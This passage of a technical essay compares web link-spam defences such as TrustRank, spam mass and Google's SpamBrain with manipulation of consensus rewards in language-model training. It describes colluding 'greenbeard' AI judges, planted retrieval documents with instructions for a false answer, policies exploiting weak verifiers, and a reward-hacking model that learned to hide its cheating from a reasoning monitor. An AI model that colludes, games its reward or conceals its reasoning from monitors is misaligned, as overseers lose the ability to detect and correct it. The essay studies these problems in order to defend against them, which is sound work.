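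A trainer doesn't need to certify identities, because the training system records which model wrote each answer. Defenders of open networks often lack this advantage. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention sybils or similar false identities, and about half either recommended certifying identities or described the problem without solving it.

This record doesn't show which answer is right, though. It can show that several judges in a pool of models come from one company, but not how often judges from different companies make the same mistake.

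The trainer can also hide the authors' names from the judges, as EigenBench does, though authors can still identify themselves with a secret word like the greenbeards'. Hiding the scoring formula probably helps less, because training reinforces whatever scores well even if the policy never sees the formula. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that some reputation systems rely only on secrecy for protection, and proposes one with a mathematical guarantee instead.

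## Trusted seeds and the propagation of trust

If random jumps never land on a link farm's pages, adding pages to the farm gains nothing. A search engine can ensure this by sending every jump to a seed set, but someone has to decide which pages belong in it. In TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, people check a small number of sites, and trust spreads from those sites through links to the rest of the web.

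### How TrustRank works

The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, a property Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. Spam pages often link to good pages, so a link is evidence for the page it points to but not for the page it comes from.

This evidence gets weaker with distance, because each further link is another chance for someone to have been fooled. It is also weaker when it comes from a page with hundreds of links, whose author probably chose each one less carefully. PageRank already accounts for both, through the damping factor and the division of a page's score among its links. TrustRank can therefore use an ordinary PageRank program with a different reset distribution:

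1. Reverse every link and compute PageRank on the reversed graph. A page scores well on this inverse PageRank if its links lead to many pages, which in turn lead to many more.
2. Have people check the pages with the highest inverse PageRank.
3. Divide the reset distribution equally among the pages that pass, and give every other page zero.
4. Compute PageRank with this reset distribution, using the original links.

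Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the method with a web of seven pages. The TrustRank scores in the table come from their paper, and the PageRank scores follow from the same links with uniform jumps.

| Page | Type | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | good | 3 and 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | good | 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | good | 5 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
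| 5 | spam | 6 and 7 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 6 | spam | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 7 | spam | none | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Pages 2, 4 and 5 have the highest inverse PageRank. If the reviewer has time to check only three pages, they check these, approve pages 2 and 4, and reject page 5. Half of the jumps then go to page 2 and half to page 4.

Page 5, a spam page, still ends up with more trust than page 3, a good page. This is because the only link on page 4 leads to page 5, and TrustRank uses the reviewer's rejection of page 5 only to keep it out of the seed set. Page 1 is also good but scores zero because nothing links to it. The three spam pages together have 34% of the total score, barely less than their 35% under PageRank. TrustRank can do much better than this only if good pages on the real web link to spam less often than they do in this example.

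### The test on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tried TrustRank on all the pages the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites. They started with the 25,000 sites that had the highest inverse PageRank, but many of these were spam. Spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large list of websites compiled by human editors, so their copies linked to a huge number of sites. Site owners can easily inflate inverse PageRank because they control their sites' outgoing links.

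The researchers removed every site that wasn't listed in a major web directory, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi then examined the top 1,250 by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable institution, such as a government agency, university or company, so that it would probably stay reliable.

To evaluate TrustRank, the researchers sorted all sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 bands, each with 5% of the total PageRank score. The top band had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. Gyöngyi checked 50 random sites from each band by hand, 1,000 in all, which brought the total he had checked to over 2,000. Of the 1,000 sites in this sample, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. The researchers then sorted the sites by TrustRank into 20 bands with the same numbers of sites as the PageRank bands.

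Under PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sites in the second band were spam, and the share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the top five bands had virtually no spam, while the eleventh had 31%. TrustRank moved spam sites from PageRank's second band down seven bands on average and left most good sites about where they were.

The improvement was mainly at the very top of the ranking. Based on the reported precision and recall, about 55 of the 135 spam sites were still in TrustRank's top ten bands. One of the paper's authors made all the judgments, which the paper acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

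### What a link farm can still gain

When no jumps land on a link farm, the formula for its target's best score reduces to

p0 = cλ/(1 − c²)

A farm with leakage λ then gains as much from one boosting page as from 10,000.

The links back to the target still help. With c = 0.85, a lone target with no outgoing links scores 0.85λ, while a target that exchanges links with a boosting page scores 3.06λ, or 3.6 times as much. Seeding therefore stops a farm from creating score with new pages, but the farm can still amplify any trust that reaches it.

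Trusted seeds also change what farms gain from alliances. If two farms each have leakage λ and their targets link only to each other, each target's score rises from 3.06λ to 5.67λ. If only one farm has leakage, its target stays at 3.06λ while its partner's rises from zero to 2.60λ. Even a large farm adds nothing to its ally's score if it has no trusted links.

A single link from a seed can greatly raise a page's score. With 178 seeds, each seed scores at least 0.15/178. If a seed has 50 links and one of them leads to a farm's target, the target scores about 1,600 times the average for 31 million sites. Under ordinary PageRank, a farm would need about 3,500 boosting pages to give its target the same score.

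Spammers therefore have more reason to seek links from trusted sites, through blog comments, expired domains or honey pots. Honey pots work especially well against TrustRank because trusted sites have good reasons to link to them.

### Seeds that favor some topics

TrustRank can't distinguish good sites from bad ones if no path of links reaches them from a seed. In the AltaVista data, 13.2 million sites had no incoming links. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this a minor problem because such sites rank low under PageRank too.

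A larger seed set doesn't necessarily spread trust to most pages. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison used about 194,000 seed pages from the Open Directory on a graph of 65 million pages, and about 80% of the pages still received no trust.

They also pointed out that TrustRank favors topics with many seeds. If a seed set has 900 pages about sports and 100 about image processing, the sports pages get 90% of the jumps, so a spam page that gets links from a few sports sites by deception may outrank good pages about image processing. Popular topics probably attract more spam as well.

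Topical TrustRank computes a separate trust score from each topic's seeds and adds the scores. In the example, each topic now gets half of the jumps. Adding the scores gives the same ranking as running PageRank once with this new reset distribution.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on about 350,000 Swiss sites, with 20,005 seeds in 20 topics. A search company had labeled 3,589 sites as spam. Most of these already ranked low, but some were in the top ten of 20 bands:

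| Ranking | Labeled spam sites in the top ten bands |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds divided at random, average of ten trials | 54.9 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with finer topics and better seeds | 33 |

None of the ten random divisions, which used groups of the same sizes as the topics, did as well as dividing by topic. For the last row, Wu and colleagues used 326 topics, dropped the least trusted half of each topic's seeds, and gave more weight to seeds and topics with high PageRank.

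Filtering the seeds made sense because 95 of the labeled spam sites were in the original seed set. Checking 20,005 sites by hand wasn't practical, so the researchers had relied on directory editors who weren't experts on spam. A spammer can also buy a trusted seed if its domain expires after an editor has approved it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which treats topics equally, can raise spam in small ones. In the sports example, each image-processing seed now gets nine times as many jumps as each sports seed, so a spammer gains more by fooling the smaller community.

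Both methods also demote many harmless pages. Wu and colleagues sampled pages from the 65-million-page graph that each method had moved to a lower band. They found spam in 30 of 148 cases for TrustRank and 50 of 164 for Topical TrustRank.

### Tracing distrust backward

Anti-TrustRank starts from known bad pages. It reverses every link and sends all random jumps to these seeds, so distrust spreads from a spam page to the pages that link to it. This method is suited to detecting link farms because boosting pages have to link to their target. Once the target is identified, the pages boosting it become suspect too.

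Distrust also spreads to honest sites that a spammer has fooled. In the seven-page example, suppose page 7 is the only bad seed. Page 5 then gets a distrust score of 0.15, the good pages 2 and 4 get 0.13 each, and the spam page 6 gets only 0.02. Page 4 receives distrust because it links to page 5, and page 2 does because it links to page 4.

In *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) tried to lower the ranking of unreliable news sites on a graph of 93.9 million domains. Removing domains that seemed to exist to sell or exchange links reduced the PageRank of unreliable sites by 10% and that of reliable sites by 2%. They compared this approach with several versions of personalized PageRank and found that including Anti-TrustRank scores improved the results.

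Google still appears to use a link score that depends on trusted sources. A court exhibit published by the US Department of Justice describes PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" and says that it contributes to a page's quality score. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* attributes remarks in the exhibit to the Google engineer HJ Kim. Another exhibit from the department says that PageRank remains a factor in Google's page quality signals. Measuring distance from a known good source is consistent with seeding, but it doesn't establish that Google uses TrustRank itself.

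### Human judges as a reset distribution

EigenBench, the benchmark in which language models judge each other, has a version that works like TrustRank. Chang and colleagues combine the models' trust matrix T with the judgments of people, who rate the models but aren't rated themselves. If the human judgments have a total weight of p, and h is the people's average trust in each model, then the scores solve

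t = (1 − p)tT + ph

This is the PageRank equation, with 1 − p as the damping factor and h as the reset distribution. At each step, a person, instead of the current model, chooses the next judge with probability p.

Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, using their constitution about kindness and a range of weights. When the people had no weight, the models' scores generally lay between the two people's scores, so the models' consensus was not far from these two people's opinions. But the two people also disagreed with each other, so whoever chooses the human judges influences the ranking.

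The experiment didn't test resistance to manipulation. Chang and colleagues ran their greenbeard test, in which some personas favored replies containing a secret word, without human judges. The equation can still suggest how much people might help. Take the earlier calculation with two greenbeards and three honest personas, where the greenbeards prefer each other's replies 99% of the time and the honest personas rate everyone equally. The greenbeards' combined share of the score would be:

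| Weight of human judgments | If people rate all five equally | If people give the greenbeards no trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 15% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 57% | 28% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% |

With a human weight of 15%, which corresponds to the usual damping factor, the greenbeards would still dominate even if they fooled no humans, because the honest personas would keep giving them trust and they would keep most of it. The formula for a seeded link farm has the same weakness, except that here the trust leaks from the honest personas. This would continue unless human judgments had a large weight or the honest models learned to recognize the trick.

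### Executed code as evidence

A check by a computer program can supply outside evidence at less cost than a person. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such a check to TTRL, the method that trains a model on the majority vote among its own answers. The method, called T3RL, has four steps:

1. The policy writes 64 answers to a question.
2. For each answer, a second model, the verifier, writes a short Python program to solve the problem, using the answer's reasoning as a hint.
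3. A computer runs the program. If the result matches the answer, that answer gets five votes instead of one.
4. The result with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

Trust spreads, in a sense, from verified answers to unverified ones in the same cluster, because every answer with the winning result gets the full reward.

The extra votes can overturn a popular wrong answer. In the earlier example, 64 rollouts contain about 26 copies of a wrong answer and 19 of the right one. If the verifier approves half of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, the right answer gets about 57 votes and the wrong one about 47. These approval rates are close to what the paper's figures imply for a small verifier. At these rates, the right answer loses if it has less than 60% as many copies as the wrong one, so verification works best before training has made the wrong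 answer more common.

T3RL did better than TTRL in all 15 comparisons of accuracy:

| Model | AIME 2024, TTRL → T3RL | AMC, TTRL → T3RL | MATH-500, TTRL → T3RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5% → 4.1% | 28.6% → 30.7% | 63.2% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5% → 8.3% | 16.9% → 19.9% | 40.0% → 42.2% |
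| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% → 17.1% | 31.3% → 34.2% | 61.6% → 63.3% |

Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, and a 5-point gain on AIME's 30 problems is only one and a half problems. But the results are consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

Running the code contributed to the improvement. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME, a verifier that only read the answers raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and one that also ran its programs raised it to 20.8%. When the policy acted as its own verifier, accuracy reached 16.7%. Letting the policy run code while writing its answers, and then taking an ordinary majority vote, made the results worse.

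T3RL's clearest gain was on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated each solution into formal constraints for a logic program to check. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T3RL. A reliable check seems to help most where training on the vote alone makes the model less accurate.

The verifier for math problems judged answers correctly about three-quarters of the time, but at most 39% of the answers it approved were right. The method therefore adds votes to approved answers and keeps the others in the count. Discarding the others worked less well.

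A very weak verifier can reduce accuracy. With a half-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy was lower than TTRL's on all three benchmarks. On MATH-500, for instance, it was 32.0%, compared with 34.6% for TTRL. This verifier often copied the policy's answer into its program and printed it, so the check confirmed whatever the policy had written.

A policy might learn to exploit this by writing solutions that lead the verifier to copy them. Such a solution would act as a honey pot, using plausible reasoning to get a wrong result approved. The paper doesn't test this kind of attack, and its largest training set has 500 problems, so it is unclear whether T3RL would prevent the collapse that He and colleagues saw on larger sets.

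### Rewards from curated facts

A reward can also be based on a collection of accepted facts. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) uses a medical knowledge graph, in which each node is a concept, such as a disease or drug, and each edge is a stated relationship between two concepts. One language model turned paths through this graph into multiple-choice questions for another to answer. To answer one, the second model might have to connect a symptom to a disease and the disease to a treatment.

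Unlike the reasoning graphs in SARL, this graph exists before the policy writes anything, so the policy can't add nodes or edges to it. The reward has one part for the final answer and one for the reasoning:

- +0.1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one
- 1.2 times the share of the path's entity terms that appear in the reasoning, plus 0.3 if at least two appear, with a penalty for repetitive text

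The second part checks whether the reasoning mentions the right concepts, but not whether it connects them correctly. A wrong answer that mentions all of them gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a correct answer that mentions none. The policy isn't given the path, but it could try to cover it by naming many related diseases and drugs.

These mentions have extra influence because Kansal and Jha used GRPO with groups of only two answers. If both answers are correct, one additional mention can decide which of them the update favors.

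Fine-tuning on worked solutions came before reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning on all 24,660 training questions gave 75.95% accuracy on a separate set of 3,675 questions. Fine-tuning on about 19,660 of the training questions and using the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning gave 83.62%. The model trained on paths of one to three steps but also improved on questions that needed four or five.

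Tests with the smaller Qwen3-8B compared different rewards:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.86% |
| Path reward only | 79.29% |
| Ordinary reward for correct answers | 79.46% |
| Strong penalty for wrong answers | 79.54% |
| Path reward and ordinary reward for correct answers | 68.03% |
| Path reward and strong penalty for wrong answers | 82.20% |
| Path reward, ordinary reward for correct answers, and two rewards for style and similarity | 55.21% |

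The path reward worked almost as well as checking the final answer, even though it didn't depend on that answer. Adding it to the strong penalty gained 2.7 points. Two other combinations did worse than fine-tuning alone, including a simple one that rewarded correct answers and path mentions. Kansal and Jha call the ordinary reward unstable in this combination and suggest conflicting signals or reward hacking caused the collapse in the last row. One of the added rewards gave credit for numbered lists and words such as "therefore", which they found often led to reward hacking.

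Curated facts can contain errors too. The training questions, the path reward and the test questions all come from the same knowledge graph, so a model that learned a mistake from the graph could score well for repeating it.

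## Detecting artificial support

TrustRank lowers spam pages in the ranking, but it doesn't identify them. A page with little trust may be a link farm's target or just obscure. A search engine can tell these apart by comparing the support a page gets from trusted pages with the support it gets from all pages.

### Spam mass

Gyöngyi, Berkhin, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed this comparison in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation* (2006). Every visit by the random surfer traces back to the surfer's last random jump. A page's PageRank therefore has two parts, one from visits that began with a jump to a good page and one from visits that began with a jump to spam. The second part is the page's spam mass.

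No search engine knows every good page, so the method estimates spam mass from a known good core, which works like TrustRank's seed set but can be much larger:

1. Compute ordinary PageRank, p, in which each page receives 1/N of the jumps.
2. Compute it again with the same links, but let jumps land only on core pages. Each core page still receives 1/N, and the other jumps don't count. Call the result p′.
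3. Calculate each page's relative mass, 1 − p′/p. This is the share of its score that didn't come from the core.
4. Flag pages that have both a high PageRank and a high relative mass.

The last step needs the minimum PageRank because a page outside the core with no incoming links always has a relative mass of 1, even though nobody has boosted it.

In an example web of 17 pages, three are in the core. An honest page has links from three good pages, two of them in the core. A farm's target has links from five boosting pages and from one core page, where the spammer posted the link in a comment. A popular page in a foreign language has links from five good pages outside the core. Each linking page has one outgoing link, and the three pages they link to have none. The table gives scores in multiples of 0.15/N, the score of a page without incoming links.

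| Page | PageRank | Part from the core | Relative mass | Relative mass, core scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest page | 3.55 | 1.70 | 0.52 | −0.76 |
| Farm's target | 6.10 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Foreign-language page | 5.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The farm's target ranks first, but only 14% of its score comes from the core, compared with almost half for the honest page.

A core is usually much smaller than the set of all good pages, which makes nearly every page look suspicious. Gyöngyi and his co-authors correct for this by scaling up the jumps to the core until they match the estimated share of good pages on the web. In the example, 11 pages are good and three are in the core, so each core page gets 11/3 times as many jumps. The honest page's mass then becomes negative, and the gap between its mass and the target's widens. Scaling doesn't help the foreign-language page, because no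 path leads from the core to it.

The same problem appeared in a test of the method on Yahoo's map of web hosts. Nearly all the hosts above the strictest threshold were spam, apart from a few groups of false positives, including Brazilian blogs, Polish sites and hosts belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. The core consisted mainly of directory, US government and university hosts, whose links rarely led to those communities. Adding well-known hosts from a neglected community to the core fixes the problem, but only if someone notices that the community has been neglected.

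A spammer can also hide a farm by getting a little real support. A page with a relative mass below 0.98 can have up to 50 times the score that the core gives it. By the earlier link-farm formula, a farm with 1,000 boosting pages stays below that threshold if it receives leakage of about 3.1/N originating in the core. One link could supply this if it came from a page with ten outgoing links and 31 times the average score, all of it from the core. Spam mass therefore limits how much a farm can multiply its honest support, but doesn't prevent it.

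### Distance, neighbors and deleted links

Some detectors measure how far away a page's support comes from. Truncated PageRank excludes the score that reaches a page within the first few clicks after a random jump. If a farm's target has no outgoing links, all its score arrives within one click, so its truncated score is zero.

But the links back to the boosting pages defeat this test. In the best farm, the target keeps 72% of its score even after ignoring everything that arrives within one click, because the surfer keeps circling between the target and the boosting pages. The average is also 72% for a web in which every page has a link. Becchetti and colleagues, who proposed truncated PageRank in 2006, also estimated how many different pages support a page at each distance. Circling doesn't raise this number. The farm's target has 1,000 supporters one click away and none farther away, whereas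 a popular honest page usually has more supporters at two clicks than at one.

Other detectors use a page's neighbors. *Know Your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2007) found that linked hosts tend to be either both spam or both honest. Its system first trains a classifier to estimate, from each host's text and links, the probability that the host is spam. It then retrains the classifier with the estimates for neighboring hosts as an added input. A host that looks honest by itself can become suspect because of the sites it links to, as under Anti-TrustRank.

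*PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (Fercoq, 2012) describes MaxRank, a method in which the random surfer can delete links. The surfer receives a penalty of 1 for visiting a known spam page, −0.2 for a known good page, and 0 for an unknown page. Deleting links adds a penalty of 4 times the share of the page's links removed. The surfer also chooses which 89% of pages the random jumps can reach. An algorithm finds the choices that give the lowest average penalty.

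Without a penalty for deletions, the surfer would delete every link between good pages and spam, and suspicion couldn't spread to unlabeled pages. With the penalty, a page that links to spam adds to the surfer's total whether the surfer keeps the link or deletes it. Suppose only one link on a page leads to future penalties, and let v be the future penalty from the page it links to. The surfer deletes that link when v is above 4/0.85, or about 4.7. Each page's future penalty serves as its spam score. The share of the surfer's visits that each page receives gives a new ranking, which leaves most pages' relative scores nearly unchanged, whereas TrustRank gives many pages scores close to zero.

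Fercoq tested MaxRank on WEBSPAM-UK2007, a public collection of 105.9 million British pages with labels for some hosts. When each method's threshold was set to find 80% of the labeled spam, the results were:

| Method | Share of flagged pages that were spam |
|---|---|
| MaxRank | 87% |
| TrustRank | 30% |
| Anti-TrustRank | 13% |

These figures overstate the accuracy of all three methods because they include the pages used as seeds, about 70% of the labeled set. Suppose 70 of every 100 spam pages were seeds. At this threshold MaxRank finds 80 spam pages, so only 10 are new, and it also flags about 12 good pages. Among pages whose labels it hadn't seen, fewer than half of those it flagged would then be spam. It would still do far better than TrustRank, which would flag about 187 good pages to find the same number of spam pages.

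### What Google did about bad links

Google began with links that site owners could label. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced nofollow, a tag that stopped links in blog comments from passing on credit. It stressed that the tag was not a vote against the site where the comment appeared. Google (2019) added separate labels for sponsored links and user-posted links, and began treating all three labels as hints, so a labeled link may still count.

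Labels don't help with people who want their links to count. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) announced the change later known as Penguin, which lowered the rankings of sites that Google believed were breaking its rules. The change noticeably affected about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones. One example of a violation was a page of garbled text whose links had nothing to do with the words around them. Google didn't reveal its detection signals, because spammers could have used them to avoid being caught.

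Google originally refreshed Penguin's list of sites only occasionally, so a site that had cleaned up its links might have to wait for the next refresh. Illyes (2016) announced in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* that the data would refresh continuously and that Penguin would devalue the spam instead of lowering the whole site's ranking.

A search engine has good reason to ignore artificial links rather than punish the site they point to. Site owners don't control who links to them, so punishing a site for its incoming links gives competitors a way to attack it. If the search engine ignores the links, the attack does nothing, and a spammer who bought them has wasted money. But the spammer loses only that money and can try again with different links.

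Google (2021) described a link spam update meant to identify and nullify spam links in several languages, though Google kept the option of acting against sites. Google (2022) extended its SpamBrain system to detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on. When SpamBrain neutralizes a link, the linked site loses the credit and, according to Google's guidance, can't regain it by making changes.

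Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain had found 50 times as many link spam sites as the previous link spam update. The announcement gives no false-positive rate. The increase alone doesn't measure accuracy, because a detector can flag more sites when it has improved, when there is more spam, or when it makes more mistakes.

#### Link schemes in 2026

Google's current policy defines link spam as links created mainly to manipulate rankings. It covers bought links, excessive exchanges, automated link building and low-value pages made to influence links. Advertisers may still pay for links if they mark them as nofollow or sponsored. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and human reviewers can impose penalties, so Google still punishes some link spam instead of only ignoring it. *Explaining SpamBrain* (Rijo, 2026) describes a system that can demote a page, remove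 it, or cancel the value its links pass on.

The policy now also forbids attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search. PPC Land notes that the link rules are substantively unchanged but now explicitly cover those answers. In Search Engine Journal's *Are We Repeating History & Risking Backlink Penalties Again?*, the consultant Dan Taylor reports seeing more link penalties in the past year than in the five years before it, though this is his impression rather than a count. He blames companies that buy links in the hope of appearing in AI answers.

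Google also keeps revising its detectors. Its September 2026 spam update took nearly 14 days to roll out (Southern, 2026, *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*).

### Planted documents and RADAR

AI systems that search the web before answering face a related problem. Someone can publish a page with a false claim, or with hidden instructions for the model, and hope that the system retrieves it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, try to remove such documents by using a graph of agreement:

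1. A language model answers the question separately from each retrieved document, using nothing else. RADAR drops documents that don't yield an informative answer.
2. A second model estimates how strongly each pair of answers supports or contradicts each other.
3. RADAR computes each answer's eigenvector centrality in the graph of support and rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1.
4. It chooses which documents to keep by minimizing a total cost.
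5. It drops any remaining answers that are unlike the rest, and a language model writes the final answer from what is left.

Step 4 minimizes the sum of three penalties. Rejecting a document adds its centrality, reduced if the search engine ranked it low. Keeping a document adds its average contradiction with the others, weighted by their centrality. Keeping one document and rejecting another that supports it adds the strength of that support. A minimum-cut algorithm, which splits a network in two by cutting the links with the smallest total weight, finds the exact minimum.

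Suppose three documents give one answer and two give another, with full support within each group and full contradiction between them. After rescaling, the three have a centrality of 1 and the two have 0. RADAR assigns a penalty of 1 for keeping either of the two and no penalty for rejecting it, so it rejects both. The calculation is the same whether the three documents are honest or planted, so if planted documents outnumbered honest ones by just one, RADAR would reject all the honest ones.

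#### How well RADAR worked

In the following tests, the planted documents contained instructions to give a false answer. The questions came from RealTimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, and DeepSeek wrote the answers. Each cell shows the accuracy, then how often the attacker's answer appeared.

| Planted documents | No defense | ReliabilityRAG, an earlier defense | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
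| 1 of 10, ranked first | 25%, 74% | 69%, 15% | 69%, 11% |
| 2 of 10, ranked first and second | 18%, 82% | 59%, 32% | 64%, 30% |
| 1 of 50, ranked first | 35%, 65% | 67%, 18% | 72%, 5% |
| 3 of 50, ranked first to third | 14%, 86% | 44%, 50% | 61%, 30% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 75% both with RADAR and with no defense, so the filter did little harm when no documents were planted. It helped a great deal against one planted document, but when three of 50 documents (6%) were planted, attacks succeeded 30% of the time.

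The number of retrieved documents probably overstates how many honest documents take part, because only those that yield an informative answer do, and many search results don't contain one. In one failure that Chen and colleagues describe, Google returned only one informative document, so an attack on the top position was enough to make RADAR give the false answer. This is the closest the paper comes to a planted majority, since its reported tests with several planted documents used two of 10 or three of 50.

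Honest sources can cause the same failure. When asked who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, RADAR named Maria Ressa but left out Dmitry Muratov. Many of the documents described the winners unclearly, so incomplete answers formed the largest group and displaced the complete one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on correct evidence forming the largest group.

For questions whose answers change over time, RADAR adds its previous answer to the graph as another node. When a planted document ranked first among 50, this raised accuracy from 48.4% to 63.6%. But the extra node can preserve an outdated answer when there is little new evidence against it.

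Chen and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade the contradiction check, in which the planted text gives an ambiguous answer such as "A or B". With 50 documents and the planted one ranked first, the success rate rose only from 5% to 8%. That is encouraging, but the attack was fixed and didn't learn from repeated attempts against RADAR, as a policy in training would.

### Looking for artificial support among rollouts

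Methods for detecting ranking manipulation on the web suggest two checks for consensus rewards. None of the majority-vote experiments described so far used either check, so the discussion below is based on the formulas, not on tests.

#### Counting copies once

A search engine can count links from a thousand pages with the same owner as one recommendation. A trainer could also count near-identical rollouts as one vote. In the earlier calculation with CoRE, eight wrong answers with the same wording could outscore 24 correct ones if the model was confident enough in them. Once merged, the eight would be a single answer with no others matching it, and so would have no support.

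A gentler version reduces a group's votes according to how similar its answers are, using the earlier formula for judges with correlated errors. Suppose 26 rollouts give a wrong answer and 19 give the right one. If the average correlation is 0.3 among the wrong answers and 0.1 among the right ones, the wrong answer gets about 3.1 independent votes and the right answer gets about 6.8, so the right answer wins.

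If the correlations are the other way around, the wrong answer wins by 7.4 to 3.0, a wider margin than before. Correct solutions to a routine problem may well look alike. CoRE relies on this and treats similar wording as a sign that an answer is right, whereas merging copies treats it as repetition. Which assumption fits better probably depends on the kind of question.

Text similarity is also an imperfect measure of dependence. A policy can word one misconception in 26 ways, and a filter that compares wording would count all 26 as independent support. If the filter affects the reward, training may favor this kind of rewording.

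The trainer also has to decide what reward the copies get. Under GRPO, a reward of 0 penalizes a copy rather than ignoring it. In the earlier group of eight with two rewarded answers, such a copy would have an advantage of −0.58, so training would make it less likely. To ignore copies in Google's sense, the trainer would have to leave them out of both the group's average and the update.

#### Removing the policy's own support

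Spam mass can also be adapted to measure how much of an answer's support comes from the policy itself. Let p be the answer's share of all votes, and p′ the part of p that comes from a core of sources outside the current policy. The answer's self-support is 1 − p′/p. Plain majority voting has no such core, so p′ is zero and every answer, right or wrong, has a self-support of 1. The measure therefore needs a source outside the current policy, such as an earlier version of it, other models or verified answers.

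An earlier version is the cheapest choice. Here are four invented cases:

| Answer | Share of votes at the start | Share now | Self-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as a habit on every question | 2% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Wrong answer that led from the start | 40% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Right answer that led from the start | 30% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Right answer the model has learned to find | 5% | 80% | 0.94 |

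This check could expose a collapse like the one in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where the model ended up answering 0 to unrelated questions, but not a wrong answer that was popular from the beginning. It would also flag a correct answer that the model had only recently learned to find, much as spam mass flagged honest sites that its core didn't reach. Training is supposed to change the model's answers, so a large change isn't by itself evidence of gaming.

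Other models would make a better core to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the models in a pool judge each other, the trainer could recompute the scores without the judgments from one developer's models and see whose scores fall. In the earlier calculation with two greenbeards and three honest personas, the greenbeards held 96% of the score. The honest judges alone would give them 40%, so their self-support is 0.58. The trainer can remove these judgments because the pool's records show who made each one. A group that spanned several developers would be harder to find, since the trainer wouldn't know whose judgments to remove.

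### Inside or outside the reward

If the reward penalizes whatever a working detector flags, the policy also learns from the detector's mistakes. The policy can raise its reward either by giving up the trick or by finding a version that the detector misses, and training favors whichever is easier to reach.

Suppose a trick has a common form that the detector catches 95% of the time and a rare form that it catches 10% of the time. At first, 99% of uses take the common form, so the detector catches about 94% of all uses. If flagged answers get no reward, the rare form earns much more on average. If each update multiplies the odds of the rare form by 1.5, the two forms are equally common after about 11 updates. After 23, the detector catches only 11% of uses. The developers see far fewer flags and may conclude that the problem is disappearing, even though the policy could be using the trick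 as often as before.

A detector that is not part of the reward does not influence which form of the trick training favors. If the form it catches and the form it misses earn the same reward, nothing in the reward shifts their proportions, and the detector keeps catching most cases. Developers can then use it to stop a run or to choose which outputs to read.

Wang and colleagues describe a related process in which evaluators and policies adapt to each other. They argue that this often stabilizes the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them. Retraining a detector on the policy's latest tricks may therefore help less than it seems, because the policy keeps adapting.

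Krishnan and Evans built a small detector into their reward, a penalty for identical Bluesky posts. The model avoided the penalty by repeating phrases within each post.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained on programming tasks learned to pass tests without solving the problems. A second model read the first model's reasoning and caught most of these attempts when its verdict did not affect the reward. When the researchers made the verdict part of the reward, the first model eventually learned to keep cheating without revealing its plans in its reasoning, so the monitor missed the cheating. The experiment supports the general argument for keeping at least one detector out of the reward, although it did not involve votes or graphs.

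A spam detector only helps searchers if it affects the rankings, which spammers can see. They can therefore always change their links and see what happens, even if Google keeps its signals secret. A trainer has more choice, and can withhold both the detector and its results from the training algorithm.

An outside check can be as simple as reading some of the answers that received full marks, which is how *Debate as Reward* found the empty templates. If 5% of such answers use a trick, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% do, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The reader also has to recognize the trick, which is easy with an empty template but difficult with a plausible wrong proof.

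Developers can still make an outside detector less reliable by using it too often. Suppose it misses 5% of bad runs, and they respond to each alarm by changing the reward and starting again. If 14 versions in a row are bad and the misses are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one passes. The developers have then selected a run for evading the detector, even though the policy never trained against it. Saving a second detector for the final version would reduce this risk.
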